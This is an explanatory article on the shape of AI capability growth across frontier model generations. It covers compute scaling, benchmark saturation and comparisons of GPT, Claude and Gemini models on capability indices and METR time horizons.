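# Exponential, diminishing or levelling off: the shape of capability gains across frontier AI generations

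## What would it mean for AI progress to be exponential, diminishing or levelling off?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the best measured capability when it is released. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other developers release new ones every few months, and observers disagree about whether the gains are growing, holding steady, shrinking or nearing a ceiling. Some of that disagreement is about evidence, but a good deal of it is about what the terms mean. "Exponential" may describe the money that developers spend, the computing power it buys, or the length of the tasks that models can finish. "Diminishing returns" has two meanings, one of which is compatible with progress continuing as before.

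### Models, compute and yardsticks

Developers train a model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text and other data at very large scale. Later stages shape it for use. One of these is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned good scores. Reasoning models have learned through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop past human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write that over the last year the later stages have started to match and overtake pre-training as the most compute-intensive part of training.

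Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and inference compute is what the trained model uses to produce an answer. Effective compute is raw compute multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms. If a new method reaches last year's result with a third of the operations, the same raw compute counts as three times as much effective compute. A generation is a major numbered step in a developer's line of models, such as GPT-4 to GPT-5. These steps vary in time, compute and method.

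Researchers mostly compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score too near the top for the test to separate them. Two measures cover longer periods. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines the time horizon in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task, in human expert time, at which a model should succeed with a given probability, usually 50%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single general-capability score, which Epoch AI estimates from results on 41 benchmarks.

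### The shapes

Each formula in the table starts at 1, and t is time in years. The numbers are only illustrations.

| Shape | Formula | Year 0 | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 + t | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Exponential | 2ᵗ | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| Logarithmic | 1 + log₂(1 + t) | 1 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Asymptotic | 3 − 2 × 2⁻ᵗ | 1 | 2.5 | 2.88 | 2.97 | 2.99 |
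| Asymptotic, S-curve | 33 / (1 + 32 × 2⁻ᵗ) | 1 | 3.7 | 11 | 22 | 29.3 |
| Superexponential (hyperbolic) | 8 / (8 − t) | 1 | 1.3 | 2 | 4 | diverges |

Linear growth adds the same amount in each period, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that each doubling brings as much growth as the whole previous history combined. The best-known exponential claim about AI capability comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's time-horizon measure and found that the frontier time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown a little over threefold a year. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* also says that AI systems are becoming over three times more capable each year. This is a further claim, because tasks three times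 as long need not take three times the ability.

Logarithmic and asymptotic growth both have shrinking gains, but only asymptotic growth has a ceiling, though people often treat the two as the same. The logarithmic row reaches 2 in year 1, 3 in year 3, 4 in year 7 and 5 in year 15. Each further point takes twice as long as the last, but the row eventually passes any value. In the plain asymptotic row, each year's gain is half the previous year's, so the gains have a finite sum and the value never passes 3. Shrinking gains alone are therefore not evidence of a ceiling.

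An S-curve (a logistic or sigmoid curve) is the asymptotic shape most easily mistaken for an exponential, because its early growth is nearly exponential. In the table, the S-curve is at 3.7 in year 2 and the exponential is at 4. The S-curve is steepest in year 5, when it reaches half its ceiling of 33, and then it flattens. Capability could also be built from several S-curves. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) multiplies several sigmoids together and proves that the product grows exponentially before the first inflection point, slows as the components flatten one by one, and plateaus after the last.

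In superexponential growth, the growth factor per period rises over time. The hyperbolic version in the table takes four years to go from 1 to 2, two years from 2 to 4 and one year from 4 to 8, and then doubles infinitely many times in the final year. Other superexponential curves stay finite at every date. For example, 2 raised to the power t²/4 gives 2, 16, 512 and 65,536 in years 2, 4, 6 and 8. The cause usually proposed is AI that speeds up AI research, so that higher capability produces a higher growth rate. Genewein and colleagues expect friction to bring growth rates down long before any singularity, which would make the curve S-shaped.

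Some early evidence suggests that AI development is speeding up. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR concluded in November 2026 that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly thanks to help from AI models. Anthropic redacted the most important data, so outsiders can't check the figure. Even if it is right, one doubling could be a single step up to a new steady rate, whereas hyperbolic growth requires the rate to keep rising.

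Growth can also be faster than linear without being exponential. The quadratic (1 + t)² gives 1, 9, 25, 49 and 81 in the years of the table. Its yearly gains keep getting bigger, but its growth factor falls from period to period. It stays ahead of 2ᵗ through year 5 (36 against 32) and falls behind in year 6 (49 against 64). "Each year's improvement is larger than the last" is therefore a much weaker claim than "progress is exponential", and a few years of data may support only the weaker one.

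### Per unit of compute, per year, per generation

The shape of AI progress depends on what it is plotted against, and arguments about AI often leave this out. Someone who says that progress is slowing may mean that capability improves less with each extra unit of compute, with each year, or with each new model, and some of these can be true without the others.

Suppose capability is the base-10 logarithm of effective compute, and effective compute grows tenfold a year. After t years, effective compute is 10ᵗ and capability is log₁₀(10ᵗ) = t.

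| Year | Effective compute | Capability | Gain in the year | Gain per added unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | | |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 100 | 2 | 1 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3 | 1 | 0.0011 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 4 | 1 | 0.00011 |

If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, a unit of compute added in the fourth year raises capability by a thousandth as much as one added in the first. Yearly progress stays constant, but only because compute keeps growing by the same factor. If compute grew by a factor of 3.2 a year instead of 10, the yearly gain would halve. If it grew only by a fixed amount each year, capability would become logarithmic in time as well as in compute.

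Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asserted nearly this relation in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, writing that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". He gave no unit for intelligence, so this is a rule of thumb and hard to test as it stands. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* contrasts the very impressive gains of recent years with the poor return on each unit of compute. One of its examples is OpenAI's own chart of o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition. The chart's compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor, and a line that looks like steady improvement shows diminishing returns.

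Returns to compute can diminish while yearly progress accelerates. In the model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the pace of progress equals research productivity times the square root of research compute, so quadrupling the compute only doubles the pace. Progress still accelerates because total compute doubles every six months and more capable models make research more productive. The model's capability index ends at AI that is better than human scientists in every domain. The first half of the index takes about 15 months and the second about 3. These figures follow from assumed parameters, so they show that this combination is possible but are not a reliable forecast.

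The gain per generation depends on what a developer puts into it. The independent writer Gwern, commenting in November 2024 under Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns*, noted that the steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 each took about 100 times more compute, and that a successor with only 10 times more could well be subtle and disappointing. In the logarithm example, a 100-fold increase adds two points and a 10-fold increase adds one, on the same curve.

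Frequent releases can also make progress look slower than it is, because each step is smaller. In Epoch AI's table of ECI scores, GPT-4 (March 2023) has 126.2 and GPT-5 (August 2025) has 150.0, a gain of about 24 points in 29 months, or roughly 10 points a year. Between December 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI went from GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro and then GPT-5.5 Pro, in steps of 1.2, 2.3 and 3.2 points. Together they come to 6.6 points in 19 weeks, or about 18 points a year. That rate is rough, since the 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro alone runs from 159.0 to 164.9. Epoch AI's trend line for the whole period since September 2024 rises 14 points a year, which is still faster than the rate between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

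### Ten times more effective compute a year

The tenfold growth in the example is close to a real estimate. Genewein and colleagues break the growth of effective compute into three factors, each with its own history:

- Better hardware raises compute per dollar by about 1.5 times a year.
- Investment in computing hardware has grown by about 2.5 times a year over the last decade.
- Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by about 3 times a year.

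The factors multiply, because each dollar buys more operations and each operation achieves more. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. Hardware and investment alone give 3.75, close to the fourfold yearly growth they cite for the largest training runs.

They stress that every factor is uncertain and that 10 is at the lower end of published estimates. They also cite a newer estimate of about 6 times a year for algorithms, which would raise the product to 22.5. If investment stopped growing instead, the product would fall to 4.5. The effect on capability depends on how it scales with effective compute. If the relationship is logarithmic, capability would gain 1.35 or 0.65 points a year instead of 1. If it is proportional, capability would grow 22.5-fold or 4.5-fold a year, and the two forecasts would be far apart within a few years.

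Genewein and colleagues hold that a tenfold yearly increase in effective compute could produce linear progress, exponential progress or anything in between. Progress is linear if each equal step in capability needs a constant multiple of effective compute, and exponential if capability grows in proportion to effective compute. They say nobody can definitively answer which it will be.

If capability is effective compute raised to the power 0.3, ten times the compute yields only about twice the capability. Returns diminish steeply, but if effective compute grows tenfold every year, capability still doubles every year, which is exponential growth. Any positive power gives exponential growth, though a smaller power makes it slower. Growth between linear and exponential requires something like the square of the logarithm of effective compute, which makes capability grow as t². Exponentially growing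 inputs with diminishing returns are therefore consistent with both linear and exponential capability growth, so they don't settle which shape progress takes.

Genewein and colleagues lean towards the view that recent progress has been faster than linear, because the *International AI Safety Report* found accelerating performance and saturation across many benchmarks. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the inference requires equal steps in benchmark scores to be equal steps in capability, a strong assumption for tests that different teams built for different purposes.

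### Two senses of "diminishing returns"

In the post Gwern commented on, the economist Scott Sumner illustrates diminishing returns by imagining someone who has fully absorbed ten well-chosen economics books and then reads a hundred more. That person would surely not know ten times as much economics, and probably not even twice as much. Sumner expected returns to diminish in the same way when language models are trained on more data.

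Gwern replied that this is true and that AI developers had known it in detail all along. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, data or training compute, and shrinking gains are part of the formula. Developers used these laws to plan their models. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* (Lu, 2026) also describes the laws as making progress predictable despite diminishing returns. Returns in this sense were diminishing all the way from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and GPT-4, so we can't tell from diminishing returns whether progress is about to stop.

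The other sense, which Gwern treats as the phrase's real meaning in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, is that results are worse than an extrapolation of the known scaling laws. Whether this was happening became a question in November 2024, when Bloomberg reported that an OpenAI model known internally as Orion had fallen short of the company's hopes. Gwern pointed out that reports of this kind don't establish the cause. The training run may have failed for technical reasons. The model may have had too little compute, in which case the scaling law predicts only a modest gain. It may have predicted text less well than it should have, which would be a break in the scaling law itself. Or it may have predicted text as well as expected without improving its benchmark scores, in which case the problem would be in the link between prediction and useful ability.

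In the logarithm example, capability rises by one point each time effective compute grows tenfold. A year that matches this rate shows diminishing returns only in the harmless sense that each added unit of compute yields less, as the law predicts. If compute grew tenfold and capability rose by only 0.6 points, results would fall below the law. An approaching ceiling would first appear as several such years in a row.

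## How much has each model generation gained?

People arguing about whether AI progress is slowing often compare OpenAI's numbered models. GPT-3 came out in May 2020, GPT-4 in March 2023, GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Because the gaps between releases shrank from 34 months to 29 and then 13, a generation can gain less than the one before it and still gain more per month.

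### From GPT-3 to GPT-5

Epoch AI compared the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Few benchmarks cover both steps, because most of the tests GPT-3 could score on at all had saturated before GPT-5 was released. For example, OpenAI's o3 had reached 93% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and its o4-mini had reached 99% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

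Epoch AI therefore chose separate tests for each pair of successive models. It looked for benchmarks that the AI community cited widely between the two releases and that the older model struggled with, then counted how many percentage points the newer model added. GPT-4 scored 42 points higher than GPT-3 on MMLU (86% versus 44%) and 67 points higher on HumanEval (67% versus 0%), according to *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete published shortly after GPT-5's release.

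GPT-5 scored 86% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 91% on Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5* page. Models from GPT-4's time scored far lower. Anthropic's Claude 2, from July 2023, scored 35% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's data. GPT-4o, which came out more than a year after GPT-4, solved 9.3% of a set of difficult mathematics problems, as Obsolete reported. Using these two models as stand-ins for GPT-4 suggests gains of very roughly 50 points on the science questions and 80 on the mathematics, about as large as those from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

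Epoch AI calls its method naive, and the method tends to show big leaps. A test that is hard for the old model leaves room for the new one to improve, and a test on which nobody makes progress is less likely to become widely cited. The comparison would probably have shown two large leaps even if progress had slowed somewhat. It is good evidence against stagnation but weak evidence about which leap was larger.

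Equal gains in percentage points also don't always represent equal progress. Epoch AI notes that going from 90% to 95% is arguably harder and more significant than going from 50% to 55%. It also lacked some scores for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, so it used a June 2023 update for GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, and GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024 for Mock AIME. The original was presumably weaker than these later versions, so Epoch AI treats the measured gains as a loose lower bound.

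METR's time horizon measures how long a task a model can complete, based on the time a person would need. At 50% reliability on programming tasks, it was nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4, and two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. Epoch AI gives the gains as 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Obsolete said this suggested a relative slowdown, but noted that GPT-5 took five months less to arrive. Adjusted for time, the gain was slightly faster for GPT-5, with the time horizon doubling every 6.2 months over 29 months, compared with every 6.6 months over 34 months for GPT-4.

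The difference is too small to mean much either way. METR's range for GPT-5 was 1 to 4.5 hours, so even if GPT-4's five minutes were exact, the gain could be from 12-fold to 54-fold.

The choice of tasks matters about as much. METR revised its task suite in January 2026, and on the new suite GPT-4's horizon is 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's is 214 minutes. That makes the gain about 61-fold, or a doubling every 4.9 months, although neither model had changed. (It would be a mistake to set this 61 against the older 36 for GPT-4, since the two figures come from different tasks.)

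### Why GPT-5 disappointed people

Much of the press read GPT-5 as a sign of slowing progress. New Scientist said so in a headline, the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall, and the New Yorker asked whether it would get much better.

Alex Wilkins, who wrote the New Scientist article, told Obsolete that the benchmarks he had in mind were MMLU and HumanEval. GPT-5 scored only a few points higher than GPT-4 on MMLU and about 26 points higher on HumanEval, where it reached 93.4%. But GPT-4 was already within 14 points of the maximum on MMLU and 33 on HumanEval, so no later model could have matched GPT-4's gain on either test, and we can't use them to judge whether progress slowed.

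Comparing GPT-5 with models that people could already use gave better support for the disappointment. The scores below come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025). GPT-4.1 is a late model in the GPT-4 line that does not reason at length, and o3 is the reasoning model that OpenAI released four months before GPT-5.

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 46.4% | 88.9% | 94.6% |
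| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 66.3% | 83.3% | 85.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software issues) | 54.6% | 69.1% | 74.9% |
| τ²-bench telecom (customer service with tools) | 34.0% | 58.2% | 96.7% |
| τ²-bench airline (customer service with tools) | 56.0% | 64.8% | 62.6% |

On the mathematics and science tests, o3 had already achieved nearly nine tenths of the gain from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. GPT-5 scored much higher than o3 on the telecom test but slightly lower on the airline test. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5 made about 80% fewer factual errors than o3 on two sets of factual questions, an improvement that wouldn't show up in most of the headline benchmarks.

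The ECI shows the same thing over a longer period. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. Epoch AI's scores for the reasoning models fall between them:

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 |
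| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |

Models had gained 21 of the 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5 by the time o3 came out. More than half of the total came in the six months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, added at most about four points, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the lead a month later with a score of only 130. Most of the gain came from reasoning models, which people had been using for months by August 2025. GPT-5 scored about three points higher than o3, which is about the width of Epoch AI's 90% interval for o3 alone (145.3 to 148.5).

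The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, described GPT-5 as a consolidation of features that OpenAI had developed since GPT-4. The center considered GPT-5 a step change over the 2023 GPT-4, which it thought was the fairer comparison, but not over o3 or competing models.

Some of the disappointment with GPT-5 was about its name. The forecaster Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, thought it would have made the most sense to call o1 "GPT-5", because o1 came closest to the kind of shift that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had brought. Obsolete made a similar suggestion about o3. Either choice would have changed the generation's total gain but hardly its yearly rate. The index rose 16.5 points in the 21 months from GPT-4 to o1, or 9.4 a year. It rose 20.9 points in the 25 months from GPT-4 to o3, or about 10 a year, which is much the same as the rate from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

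### Frequent releases make for small leaps

How big an improvement a new model feels like depends on the pace of progress multiplied by the time since the last model people used. GPT-4 benefited from a long gap because ChatGPT launched in late 2022 on technology that was already nearly a year old, as Obsolete points out. Users who moved to GPT-4 a few months later got well over a year of progress at once.

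GPT-4 then led the ECI for about a year, according to Epoch AI. The second-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, with a median lead of about seven weeks.

At the recent trend of 14 points a year, seven weeks of progress adds about 1.9 points, which is less than the uncertainty in a typical score. Even at this faster pace, a user who always switches to the newest model would never see anything like the 24-point jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5. If OpenAI had released nothing between those two models, GPT-5 would have looked like a huge leap while being exactly as capable as it is now.

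OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 made things worse. The company withdrew its older models without warning, the launch had bugs, and users couldn't easily tell which model was answering them. ChatGPT sent some questions to a fast model and others to a reasoning model, so two people could form quite different impressions of GPT-5. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that benchmarks AI models, found that the version for developers set a new record at high reasoning effort but was only about as good as GPT-4.1 at minimal effort. Sam Altman had also raised expectations by comparing the model to having a PhD-level adviser on any topic.

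Wildeford, who disputed the claim that progress was slowing, still called GPT-5 incremental and said it should disappoint only people with unrealistic expectations. He had predicted a METR time horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% range from 1.4 to 4.4 hours, and METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes. Because he based his forecast on past trends, the close result is decent evidence that the trend had continued, though his range was wide enough to allow for a moderate slowdown or speed-up.

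When OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024, some people thought reinforcement learning might bring extremely fast progress during 2025. Wildeford argued that if they had been right, GPT-5 should have been well above the trend, and it wasn't. GPT-5 was therefore evidence against a sharp acceleration, but roughly neutral on whether the existing trend would continue.

Progress could be slowing in what people can do with the models even if benchmark scores don't show it. The original GPT-3 could barely follow instructions. Later models could, which made them useful to ordinary people for the first time. Obsolete grants that a threshold like this can matter more than many points on a test, and that fewer such thresholds remain as models improve. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 could then be as large in capability as the one before it and still change less for most users. Testing this requires evidence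 about use rather than test scores.

The disappointment with GPT-5 had some influence in Washington. Two days after the release, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". But while GPT-5 ranked first of the 136 models Epoch AI tracked at its release, by late November 2026, 15 months later, it was tied for 71st among 242.

### GPT-6 Astra and the rival lines

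The ECI can be used to compare later generations and other developers' models. Epoch AI re-estimates all scores together when new results come in, so values can shift a little between editions. GPT-4 is listed at 125.8 or 126.2, and GPT-6 Astra at 166 or 167. The table uses 126 for GPT-4 and 166 for Astra, the score Lee gives in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

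| Step | ECI | Gain | Time | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 126 to 150 | 24 | 29 months | 10 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 150 to 166 | 16 | 13 months | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 130 to 152 | 22 | 17 months | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 152 to 164 | 12 | 9 months | 16 |
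| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) to Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 144.6 to 154.0 | 9.4 | 8 months | 14 |

The step to GPT-6 Astra was a third smaller than the step to GPT-5, but it took less than half the time, so the gain per year rose by half. If Astra's score is taken as 167, the gain is 17 points and the rate about 16 points a year, which is still a smaller step at a faster rate.

Progress sped up midway between GPT-4 and GPT-5, not when GPT-5 came out. The best score rose by only about 4 points in the 15 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then by 20 points in the 14 months up to GPT-5. Comparing only the numbered models averages these two periods into a gain of 10 points a year, so it doesn't show the change of pace.

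The Claude and Gemini lines gained at nearly the same rate as OpenAI's over the periods in the table, so the result is unlikely to depend on how one company names its models. However, the three lines were scored on many of the same benchmarks, so any bias in those would affect all three. The individual scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4, so the last row could be from about 10 to about 20 points a year even if the score for Gemini 2.5 Pro were exact.

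Anthropic's releases show how arbitrary the steps between generations are. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* page gives that model a score of 156, four points more than its predecessor, released ten weeks earlier. Claude Fable 5 followed in June 2026 with 161, and ProPakistani reported that it took first place from GPT-5.5 Pro by one point. It was Anthropic's first lead since Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A one-point lead is weak evidence of a real difference when the uncertainty intervals are several points wide, but the rise from 152 to 164 over nine months is too large to be noise alone.

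A single score also hides differences between fields. Epoch AI calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering on the same scale, so a model that scores 170 in mathematics does as well in that field as a model with an overall score of 170 would be expected to. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Astra's overall score was 166, four points above the 162 of GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous OpenAI model available to users.

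By late November 2026 the best score on the index had reached 173, six or seven points above Astra's score in September. Taken at face value, that is about half a year's progress in eleven weeks. A yearly rate based on this gain would be unreliable, because re-estimation may account for some of the difference and the uncertainty in each score is large compared with the gain.

### GPT-6 Astra on a second index

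Artificial Analysis (2026) also found a moderate step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. On its Intelligence Index, Astra scored 53, six points more than Sol and level with Claude Fable 5.1. The gain was very uneven:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench v4.0 | 40% | 59% |
| AutomationBench-AA (business workflows) | 60% | 69% |
| GDP.pdf (reasoning over professional documents) | 27% | 31% |
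| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | 92% | 51% |
| DeepSWE (a component of the coding index) | 72% | 68% |

Astra also lost about 45 points on GDPval-AA v2, a test of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations that uses Elo ratings, which score each model by its results against competitors. Artificial Analysis observed that Astra took far fewer turns on these tasks than Sol (24 against 45). That could explain the drop, though nobody has shown that it does. The step to GPT-6 was a large gain, a small gain or a slight decline, depending on the tests chosen.

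A six-point gain on Artificial Analysis's index doesn't conflict with a four-point gain on the ECI, because the two use different units. Artificial Analysis's index is less useful over long periods because the company changes the component tests, so only scores from the same version are comparable. GPT-5 scored 68 in August 2025, higher than Astra's 53, but nobody thinks GPT-5 is the better model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61 on 1 September 2026 and 47 eight days later on a new version of the index. Artificial Analysis's *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* now gives Astra 57.

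The Claude line improved in small, frequent steps on the early September version of the Artificial Analysis index, as it did on the ECI. Claude Fable 5 scored 62, Claude Opus 5 scored 63 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66. Fable 5.1 came about three months after Fable 5, scored four points higher and cost 20% more per task.

### Gains in cost as well as scores

Model generations also improve in price and speed, which neither index counts in its score. Obsolete calculated that processing a million tokens (the words or word fragments that a model reads and writes) cost $37.50 on GPT-4 and $3.44 on GPT-5, an elevenfold drop. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, against 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That gain is modest, but the time per task also fell by about half, from roughly 75 minutes to roughly 40. Costs don't fall with every release,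 however. Artificial Analysis found that, at maximum effort, Astra was about 60% more expensive per task than Sol.

OpenAI launched its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, and 9 points higher on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work, at less than a third of the cost in both cases. These are OpenAI's own figures, on tests it chose to present. If they hold up, the fall in cost over eleven weeks was more striking than the rise in scores. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released at about the same time, scored slightly higher than Gemini 4 Carbon on Artificial Analysis's index, at about 17% lower cost per task.

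GPT-6.2 Astra was also poorly received, but for a different reason from GPT-5. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the blogger thezvi, reports mostly negative feedback from users and describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. Altman called the new models very smart and said that OpenAI had more work to do on making them nice to work with. Few people had described GPT-5 as very capable but hard to direct. Users can evidently be disappointed whether or not a model's scores have risen much, so their disappointment is a poor guide to the size of the gain.

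## Why do scores on a single benchmark flatten?

A model that answers 44% of a test's questions correctly can gain at most 56 more points. Yearly gains on any such test must therefore eventually shrink to zero, whether models are improving steadily, slowing down or speeding up.

### From ability to score

Psychometricians often connect ability and score with a logistic formula. Ability is a number θ with no upper limit, and each question has a difficulty b on the same scale. The formula assumes that each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) by the same factor, e, or about 2.72:

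p / (1 − p) = e^(θ − b)

Solving for p, the chance of a correct answer, gives

p = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

If ability rises by the same amount every year, p traces an S-curve over time. Its slope is proportional to p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 at a score of 50%, 0.09 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%. In the table, ability rises by one unit a year.

| Year | Ability minus difficulty | Odds of success | Score | Gain in points |
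|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0.05 | 5% | |
| 1 | −2 | 0.14 | 12% | 7 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.37 | 27% | 15 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 23 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 23 |
| 5 | 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 15 |
| 6 | 3 | 20 | 95% | 7 |
| 7 | 4 | 55 | 98% | 3 |

A reader might conclude that progress was accelerating if they saw only the first four rows, or levelling off if they saw only the last four.

The logarithm of the odds (the log-odds) undoes the distortion, because it equals θ − b. Going from 50% to 55% raises the log-odds by 0.20, while going from 90% to 95% raises the log-odds by 0.75, so the same five points represent nearly four times as large a gain in ability. The first step also removes a tenth of the errors, and the second removes half. The scale is compressed in the same way at the bottom, where going from 5% to 10% also raises the log-odds by 0.75.

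These numbers assume that the logistic formula describes how ability turns into correct answers. A different formula would give somewhat different numbers, but any score with a maximum has to flatten as it approaches that maximum.

A score can also stall well short of the top because real tests mix easy and hard questions. Suppose half of the questions have difficulty −3 and the other half +3. As ability rises from −1 to 1, the score rises only from 45% to 55%, because models already answer most of the easy half correctly and still miss most of the hard half. Over the next two units of ability, the score rises from 55% to 75%.

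### Curves fitted to real scores

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) tested which shape real scores follow, using published results for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025. Krakauer tracked the best score so far on each of five benchmarks, then fitted a straight line and two S-curves to each series. The S-curves were the logistic curve and the Gompertz curve, which is lopsided and approaches its ceiling more slowly than the logistic curve.

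Krakauer chose between the fits using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards closeness to the data and penalises extra parameters. A lower AIC is better, and a difference of less than about 2 is usually too small to matter. GSM8K contains grade-school mathematics problems, and MATH contains competition mathematics problems.

| Benchmark | Best fit | AIC gap between the line and the better S-curve | Estimated ceiling | Data points |
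|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Logistic | 12.9 | 92% | 8 |
| MATH | Line | 7.5 | | 9 |
| HumanEval | Gompertz | 2.3 | 104% | 10 |
| MMLU | Logistic | 1.1 | 94% | 7 |
| GSM8K | Line | 0.8 | | 10 |

The comparisons are clear only for GPQA Diamond and MATH, and the other three are close to ties. Even the GPQA Diamond result is shaky, because each S-curve has four parameters (five counting the size of the random error) and there are only eight data points. The standard small-sample correction to AIC would add 30 to the logistic curve's score and 6 to the line's, which would reverse the choice. Eight points are therefore too few to settle the matter, although the line can't be correct either, since it would soon pass 100%.

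The estimated ceilings deserve even less trust. HumanEval's 104% is impossible. The 94% for MMLU is at least plausible, but the fit can't reveal whether it comes from a limit of the models or from bad questions in the test. Krakauer himself says that the small sample makes rigorous conclusions provisional. (Curves fitted to time horizons run into much the same difficulty.)

### From launch to the latest scores

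ARC-AGI is a series of abstract puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI systems. For the second version, ARC-AGI-2, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten members of the public attempted each task and at least two of them solved it. A score of 100% is therefore possible. The best of the 15,154 entries in the 2025 competition scored 24%, a record for competition entries. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the puzzles, ranks these entries separately from frontier models.

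ARC-AGI-3 replaced the static puzzles with small games without instructions. When ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

OpenAI advertised a different figure for Astra, 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the effect of these two features on GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol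 solved all six levels with both features enabled.

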